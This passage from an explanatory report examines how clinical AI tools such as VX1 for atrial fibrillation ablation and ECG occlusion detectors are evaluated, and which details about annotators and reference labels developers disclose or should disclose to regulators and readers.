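*Artificial intelligence software standardizes electrogram-based ablation outcome for persistent atrial fibrillation* (2022) comes closest to testing the software against cardiologists' own choices. Seventeen operators at eight centres used VX1 to guide ablation in 85 patients. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group in which trained operators had found dispersion by eye. They did not assign patients to the two groups at random.

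After one procedure guided by VX1, 86% of patients were free from atrial fibrillation and 54% were free from any atrial arrhythmia. Neither figure differed significantly from the control group's. Results were similar at the primary and satellite centres, which the researchers took as evidence that the software makes outcomes more consistent. Jean-Paul Albenque, one of the investigators, told Healio (2022) that the technology didn't seem to have a long learning curve.

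These results are consistent with VX1 reproducing what trained operators do, but the study was too small to establish that the two methods are equally good. Even if the control group also had 85 patients, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 percentage points for atrial fibrillation and 15 for any arrhythmia. The similar results also don't show that dispersion is a good target, because operators in both groups were looking for it.

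### Evidence since the trial

*Women with persistent atrial fibrillation need more than pulmonary vein isolation* (Deisenhofer, Seitz and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of TAILORED-AF, found a clearer benefit in women. After one AI-guided procedure, 56% of women were free from any atrial arrhythmia, compared with 38% after vein isolation alone. The figures for men were 62% and 61%. Only 77 of the patients were women, so the difference needs confirmation in another trial. The subgroup figures don't quite match the original results. After vein isolation alone, 50% of women and 70% of men were free from fibrillation, a combined rate of about 66%, but the trial paper gives 70%. The two papers probably calculated the rates differently.

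The other new studies had no control group. The largest is RESTART, which Hummel, Zei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reablation of atrial fibrillation targeting electrogram dispersion in patients with isolated veins*. It tested AI-guided ablation in patients whose atrial fibrillation had returned even though their veins were still isolated. A year after the repeat procedure, 77 of 93 patients (83%) were free from atrial fibrillation and 65 (70%) were free from any atrial arrhythmia.

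Volta compares these results with success rates of 29% to 37% in earlier studies of similar patients, according to Cardiac Rhythm News (2026). But these results cover only 93 of the 213 patients who enrolled. Most of the others left because their veins had reconnected, and 14 left because the operators couldn't induce fibrillation. Patients had 24-hour recordings at only three visits, so the researchers could easily have missed short episodes. The trial had no control group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the software and how much from the choice of patients and the monitoring.

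Results were worse at the German Heart Centre in Berlin. *Ablation guidance by artificial intelligence in a real-world cohort* (Heil, Dagres and colleagues, 2026) looked back at 27 patients who had AI-guided ablation there. Arrhythmia returned in 60% of those with persistent fibrillation and 33% of those with intermittent fibrillation.

A program that uses a different rule has produced results at least as good as Volta's. In *Personalized, algorithm-guided pulsed field ablation for persistent atrial fibrillation* (2026), Chaumont, Meral and Anselme used software that measures the local cycle length and how much of that cycle the activation fills, and ablated the areas it highlighted in 50 patients. After a median of 407 days, 46 patients (92%) were free from fibrillation and 40 (80%) were free from any atrial arrhythmia. The two programs may well highlight some of the same tissue. But if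 ablation guided by different rules can be followed by equally good outcomes, a good outcome is weak evidence for any one rule.

The long procedures in TAILORED-AF may be due more to the ablation tool than to the software. *Artificial Intelligence–guided Extra-pulmonary Vein Repeat Ablation with the Pentaspline Pulsed Field Ablation* (Nair, Gabrah and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 repeat procedures using a catheter that treats a larger area with short electrical pulses. The procedures took an average of 75 minutes, including 14 minutes of mapping. After six months, 22 of the patients had no recurrence of any atrial arrhythmia.

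Volta Medical's *Long-Term Evaluation of TAILORED Vs Anatomical Ablation Strategy for Persistent Atrial Fibrillation*, now under way, is due to follow about 278 of the original trial's patients for five years. During that time, doctors may use any technique for repeat procedures, whichever group a patient was in. Differences between the groups will therefore depend more and more on later treatment.

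### Choosing an outcome

Researchers also have to choose and define an outcome, and their conclusion can depend on the choice. Volta's product labelling for AF-Xplorer used to include a warning that the clinical significance of using it to find ablation sites "has not been established by clinical investigations". In May 2025, after Volta submitted the TAILORED-AF results, the FDA cleared the product without that statement (FDA, 2025, K243812). The cleared use is still to help operators mark dispersed electrograms on a map. Clearance means that the FDA found the product substantially equivalent to an earlier one. It does not mean that the FDA ruled the labels correct.

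Volta's summary for the FDA describes other outcomes that make the advantage look smaller. Quality of life improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Patients in the AI-guided group were somewhat more likely to be taking drugs to control their heart rhythm at 6 and 12 months, partly because they had more tachycardias. Among patients free from fibrillation, 91 of 158 in the AI-guided group had taken no such drugs since the third month, compared with 82 of 124 in the other group. These patients made up 51% of all those analysed in the AI-guided group and 46% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

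Drugs don't explain the main result, however. Among the 306 patients who were not taking them at 12 months, 86% in the AI-guided group and 68% in the other group were free from fibrillation.

Heart rhythm and quality of life can diverge even when no AI is involved. In the PVI-SHAM-AF trial, 262 patients received either ablation or a sham procedure with sedation but no catheter in the heart (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). After six months, 73% of the ablation group and 52% of the sham group were free from fibrillation. Scores on a quality-of-life questionnaire rose by 19.8 points after ablation and 15.7 after the sham, but this difference was not significant. Most of the people invited had declined to take part, and those with severe symptoms may have been especially reluctant to risk a sham.

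An earlier, smaller trial found that patients felt better after real ablation. According to the American College of Cardiology's *SHAM-PVI* (2024), the burden of fibrillation among 126 patients fell by 60% after ablation and 35% after a sham procedure, and symptoms and quality of life also improved substantially. Both trials found that ablation improves rhythm, but their results differ on how much patients notice.

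In RESTART, Volta reports a 19.7-point improvement on the same questionnaire. That is almost the same as the improvement after ordinary ablation in PVI-SHAM-AF, and only four points more than after the sham. The patients and the length of follow-up were different, but an improvement of this size isn't evidence that the software chose the right sites.

Developers can also train a model on patient outcomes instead of expert labels. *Artificial Intelligence–driven Detection, Mapping, and Personalized Therapy for Atrial Fibrillation* describes a model by Tang and colleagues that predicts whether an arrhythmia will return within a year of ablation. In 156 patients, its AUC was 0.73 with electrograms alone and 0.86 with ECGs and clinical data added. No expert had to decide whether a signal was dispersed. But the model predicts a patient's outcome and doesn't identify where to ablate. Its training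 labels also depend on the treatment, because two patients with identical electrograms could have different outcomes if one had a more skilful operator.

### ECGs checked against angiograms

For some signals, researchers can check for the condition directly soon after the recording. When an ECG suggests a heart attack, cardiologists may inject dye into the coronary arteries and take X-rays. The resulting angiogram shows whether an artery is blocked, which provides a reference standard even for a task on which emergency residents agreed barely more often than chance.

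Labeling cases by outcome also separates the disease from the pattern that doctors look for. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* explains that the traditional diagnosis, ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), describes a pattern on the ECG, while an occlusion is a blocked artery, and a patient can have one without the other. The review cites an international evaluation in which an AI model detected about 81% of the occlusions found by angiography, with specificity above 90%, while the STEMI criteria detected about 33%. If the evaluators had used the STEMI criteria as the reference standard, the occlusions that only the model found would have counted as false alarms.

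Angiography has a different problem, because doctors don't perform it on everyone. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* covers 2,523 patients for whom doctors had already called in the emergency catheter team, so it leaves out patients whose doctors had missed the signs on the ECG. The model flagged 93.8% of patients whose heart attack was traced to a specific artery, and correctly cleared 79.7% of those who had no heart attack. But 82% of the patients were in the first group and only 133 were in the second.

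Suppose 100 patients have a blocked artery, and doctors recognise 80 of them and send them for angiography. If a model detects 72 of those 80 but only 8 of the other 20, its sensitivity is 80%, but it appears to be 90% when measured only on patients who had angiography. Measured specificity can be too low, because the patients without a blockage who had angiography are those whose ECGs looked worrying. In *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, specificity was only 72.9% among patients already on the emergency pathway. That study also excluded 150 of 454 emergency calls, some because the patient had died before the procedure or had no ECG available.

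Delay is another source of error, since a blocked artery may reopen between the ECG and the angiogram. The study of 2,523 patients graded blood flow through the responsible artery. The model flagged 96.3% of patients with little or no flow and 86.9% of those with normal flow. If researchers counted only arteries still blocked at angiography as positive, the flagged patients with normal flow would become false positives. The model's answers for them would not have changed, and some may have been right when the ECG was recorded.

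That study also used a blood test for troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. The test can show that the muscle is injured, but not that a blocked artery caused the injury. Together, the test and angiography identified 314 patients who had a heart attack but no artery responsible for it. These patients therefore don't clearly belong to either class, and the sensitivity and specificity above were calculated without them.

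Even an accurate measurement of the artery doesn't show that using the model helps patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* describes an analysis of 1,032 emergency cases in which AI would have raised sensitivity from 71% to 92% and cut false activations from 41.8% to 7.9%. The researchers ran the model after the cases were over, so no doctor acted on its output. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* also does not show whether finding more occlusions improves outcomes.

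### Fetal heart traces and cord blood

During labour, doctors and midwives read the baby's heart rate trace for signs that the baby is short of oxygen. After birth, they can measure the acidity of blood from the umbilical cord, which rises when a baby has been short of oxygen. This measurement doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the trace, but researchers still have to choose the level of acidity that counts as abnormal, and treatment can change the acidity before anyone measures it.

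If a trace looks alarming, however, the obstetrician may deliver the baby quickly. Suppose a model correctly flags 100 babies who are becoming short of oxygen, and prompt delivery prevents abnormal acidity in 60 of them. Scoring the model against cord blood gives 40 true positives and 60 false positives, although every warning was justified. The model can also be given a false negative when it correctly reads a trace as normal and the baby runs short of oxygen an hour later. Hospitals that take cord blood only after difficult births add the same selection problem as angiography.

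## What should developers disclose about the labels behind a performance figure?

Developers should disclose who labelled the test data, how often they disagreed and how the final label was chosen, because readers can't interpret a performance figure without these details. In the United States and the European Union, binding rules mostly require developers to give such details to regulators. Guidelines for publishing the details are voluntary unless a journal enforces them.

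### Guidelines for research papers

Three reporting guidelines cover most studies of clinical classifiers: CLAIM for AI in medical imaging, TRIPOD+AI for models that predict a diagnosis or a later outcome, and STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy. According to the EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of such guidelines, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* appeared in September 2025, and the current version of CLAIM is a 2024 update.

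The table compares what researchers should report under each guideline. The CLAIM entries come from *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024), and the TRIPOD+AI entries come from *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024). The STARD-AI entries are based on a paraphrase in *AUDIT-AI*, a study of programs that detect AI-written text.

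| Guideline | Annotators | Disagreement | Access to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CLAIM** | Number, qualifications, instructions and training | Methods for measuring it, reducing it or resolving it | Whether the data are available |
| **STARD-AI** | Who labelled the data, their expertise and their procedure | How researchers handled indeterminate results | Availability of data and code, and whether researchers stored the model's outputs |
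| **TRIPOD+AI** | Qualifications and demographic characteristics, if the outcome requires subjective judgement | No item | Availability of the study data |

CLAIM has the most detailed items on annotators, but it doesn't cover studies of electrogram dispersion because electrograms aren't images. In CLAIM, Tejani and colleagues ask for methods to measure variability, reduce it "and/or" resolve discrepancies, so a paper can meet this item by describing its adjudication without reporting a kappa. None of the three guidelines explicitly calls for a measure of agreement on each class.

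An older checklist for journal reviewers, in *Best Practices and Scoring System on Reviewing A.I.-based Medical Imaging Papers* (Kline, Kitamura and colleagues, 2022), goes further in some ways. It includes the time annotators spent, the software they used and their variability. But Kline and colleagues want variability assessed only "if possible", and that item is worth two of the 70 points a paper can earn.

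### Duties to regulators

Under the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, a company should explain in its submission how it established the reference standard, how uncertain that standard is and how it handled unclear or missing results. If clinicians supplied the labels, the company should also describe their grading protocol and how it adjudicated their readings, and assess how much the readings varied within and between clinicians.

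This guidance is still a draft. The FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026, then made it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). Even the final version will be advisory, since guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", according to an FDA statement quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens.

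The FDA can, however, attach binding conditions to a type of device. It did so in *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*, its review of software that checks ECGs for a heart muscle disease. Companies that make this type of software must describe in their study protocols how they adjudicated the labels in the training and test data, but the protocols go to the FDA and not necessarily to the public. The device's labelling must include the test methods and results, but it isn't specifically required to cover the annotators or their agreement.

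In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires makers of diagnostic devices to state the limits of the devices' accuracy. The Artificial Intelligence Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most medical AI that needs outside assessment before sale. Developers of these systems must use data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, document their labelling procedures, and declare accuracy in the instructions for use. These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. As adopted in 2024, the Act would apply them from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

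Neither European law specifically requires developers to report a figure for agreement between annotators. A developer could state an accuracy of 90% in the instructions and describe the labelling only in technical files, which regulators can inspect but hospitals normally can't.

### What research papers report

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combines earlier audits of 421 imaging studies and scores the studies against the 2020 version of the checklist. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. Fewer than half of the papers omitted variability between annotators, whereas 11 other items were missing from at least half. But between 1997 and 2024, later papers were somewhat less likely to report this variability or to explain their choice of reference standard, possibly because more researchers now use public data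 sets that other people labelled.

Smaller reviews can find worse reporting. *Comparative Performance of Deep Learning and Radiologists* examined eight studies of AI for prostate MRI and found that six gave too little information on how they measured or reduced variability between readers.

A paper's claim to follow a checklist is not enough. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* found that 59% of papers that said they followed CLAIM offered no proof. When reviewers checked individual items, an average of 81% of the claims were valid.

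Auditors, like annotators, disagree with one another. *AID-RT*, a proposal for documenting AI in radiotherapy, cites a test in which six researchers scored ten papers using two common checklists and agreed no better than chance. Only three of the 28 CLAIM reviews that used several readers analysed how reliable those readers were. The median of 68% is therefore less certain than it looks.

These audits cover research papers. Public device summaries can be even less informative, and Volta's give no figure for agreement between experts.

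### Reading one FDA review closely

Readers can learn a lot from a longer public document such as the FDA's review of Viz HCM, but some information can still be missing. Viz.ai's software checks ordinary ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle, and suggests which patients need further tests. In a test on 3,196 cases from three Massachusetts hospitals, its sensitivity was 68.4% and its specificity was 99.1%.

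One cardiologist set the reference label for each case by reviewing the patient's chart and any available scans. The document is unclear about how many cardiologists did this in total. A second cardiologist labelled 60 of the cases, 30 positive and 30 negative, to check consistency, but the document doesn't give the result. Even if the two had agreed on all 30 negatives, the rate of disagreement across all negatives could still plausibly be as high as 10%. That matters because if just 1% of the 2,905 negative labels were wrong, there would be 29 wrong labels, more than the software's 25 apparent false positives.

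Some of the negative labels may be wrong. Where no scan was available, a case counted as negative if the chart didn't mention HCM, so a patient whose doctors had missed the disease would be labelled healthy. At the 0.2% prevalence assumed in the FDA document, about six of the negatives would have HCM, and the software might flag four of them. Those four correct flags would be counted as false positives. Correcting their labels would raise the positive predictive value from 13.7% to about 16%, a change well within the published margin of error.

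Similar mistakes in the training data are harder to correct for. The company apparently also labeled training cases as negative when they had no diagnosis code for HCM. The software could therefore have learned to classify the kinds of HCM that doctors tend to miss as negative, and the test would have counted those answers as correct.

The cardiologists also used the Cornell or Sokolow-Lyon criteria, which are rules for detecting a thickened heart from the size of the waves on an ECG, to confirm the disease. If these criteria influenced the final label, the reference standard depended partly on the same signal the software reads, which could inflate the software's score. The document doesn't explain how the cardiologists weighed the criteria against the scans.

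Sensitivity was 72% at the two Boston hospitals combined and 58% in Salem. The patients in Salem may have had less obvious disease, or a different cardiologist may have labelled their cases less strictly. Readers can't tell these explanations apart without knowing who labelled which cases.

None of this shows that the software works badly. The test used separate hospitals and a reference standard based on more than the ECG, so it is better evidence than a test against one person's reading of the same trace. But a sentence on the 60 repeated cases and a count of the negative cases that had scans would have answered two of the main questions about the labels.

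### Seven disclosures

The table lists the information that would prevent the most common misreadings of a performance figure.

| Disclosure | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| **Number of annotators and their training for the task** | One doctor's opinion represents the whole profession |
| **Whether the same people labelled the training data** | A model that repeats its teachers' mistakes is accurate |
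| **Time allowed and information available** | Software that beats hurried doctors is more skilled than they are |
| **Agreement on each class** | Experts who agree about healthy patients also agree about the disease |
| **Number of disputed cases and what happened to them** | A score on clear cases applies to every patient |
| **Model's score against each expert** | A high score against a majority vote means the model agrees equally well with everyone |
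| **Individual labels** | The developer's reference standard is the only reasonable one |

Developers can report agreement on each class in very little space. Suppose two experts label 1,000 segments. Both call the same 30 positive, and each calls another 30 positive that the other rejects. They agree on 94% of segments, yet each rejects half of the other's positives. If the developer publishes the four counts (30, 30, 30 and 910), readers can calculate these figures, kappa and any similar measure. If five annotators label every segment, readers can calculate Fleiss' kappa from the number of segments that received each number of positive votes, from zero to five.

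Scores against individual experts can distinguish models that score the same against a majority vote. Suppose three experts agree on 70 of 100 cases, and each is outvoted on 10 of the other 30. One model copies expert A. A second follows the majority on every disputed case but is wrong on 10 of the cases where all three agree. Both models score 90% against the majority vote, but the first scores 100% against expert A and 80% against each of the others, while the second scores 80% against all three.

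| | Majority vote | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model that copies expert A** | 90% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| **Model that errs on 10 agreed cases** | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A hospital whose cardiologists judge cases as expert B does would find that both models agree with them equally often. The first model would disagree with them only on cases where experts differ, but half of the second model's disagreements would be on cases that no expert found doubtful.

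Individual labels are the most useful disclosure because other researchers can use them to try a different reference standard. The developer also has to record why a label is missing. In the breast cancer data that Olayinka analysed, 607 of 11,440 possible labels were missing because a reader hadn't annotated that part of the slide. The data set distinguished these from cases in which a reader had looked and found nothing. Otherwise, a researcher could easily have counted the missing labels as negatives. Labels were missing more often when readers saw an algorithm's suggestions (9.0%) than when they didn't (1.6%).

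### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

The most serious practical obstacle to measuring disagreement is expert time. One cardiologist would need about 470 hours to relabel 100,000 segments at 17 seconds each, the limit per decision in Volta's test. But a developer can estimate disagreement from a random sample. Five experts could each label the same 300 segments in 85 minutes, or about seven hours in total. If each segment came from a different patient and two of the experts agreed on 85% of them, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

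A small sample works less well for rare classes. If 5% of segments are positive, a random sample of 300 will contain only about 15 positives. The developer can include more of the segments that the first annotator or the model called positive, then weight the results to match the full test set. Some labels also take much longer to produce. If a chart and imaging review takes 15 minutes, 300 cases will take each expert 75 hours. For a very rare disease, the only available specialists may also have labelled the training data, an overlap the developer can't fix but can disclose.

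Patient privacy is a good reason not to publish recordings but a weaker reason to withhold annotators' votes. A file with a random case number and five yes-or-no answers reveals almost nothing about a patient, as long as the developer leaves out dates, hospitals and rare diagnoses. The annotators' privacy may be harder to protect. Doctors might not want colleagues or lawyers to see how often they were outvoted, and code names offer little protection if a paper names all three members of a panel. In such cases, developers could publish vote counts and give individual labels only to researchers who agree to keep them confidential.

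Companies can reasonably treat training labels as trade secrets, since a competitor with the recordings and the labels could train a similar product. Annotators' votes on a test set are worth much less to a competitor who doesn't have the recordings. A detailed annotation manual may have commercial value, but readers can't know what the software is meant to detect unless the company discloses at least the main definitions.

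Developers may have a stronger reason to withhold agreement figures than to publish them, because a company that reports a kappa of 0.5 can look worse than a rival that reports none, even if the rival's labels are poorer. Voluntary disclosure therefore penalises openness, which is an argument for applying the same requirement to everyone. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The comment doesn't address labels specifically, but its concern is fair if every developer has to recruit a large panel of annotators or release all its data. It is a much weaker objection to requiring developers to publish the vote counts they already have.
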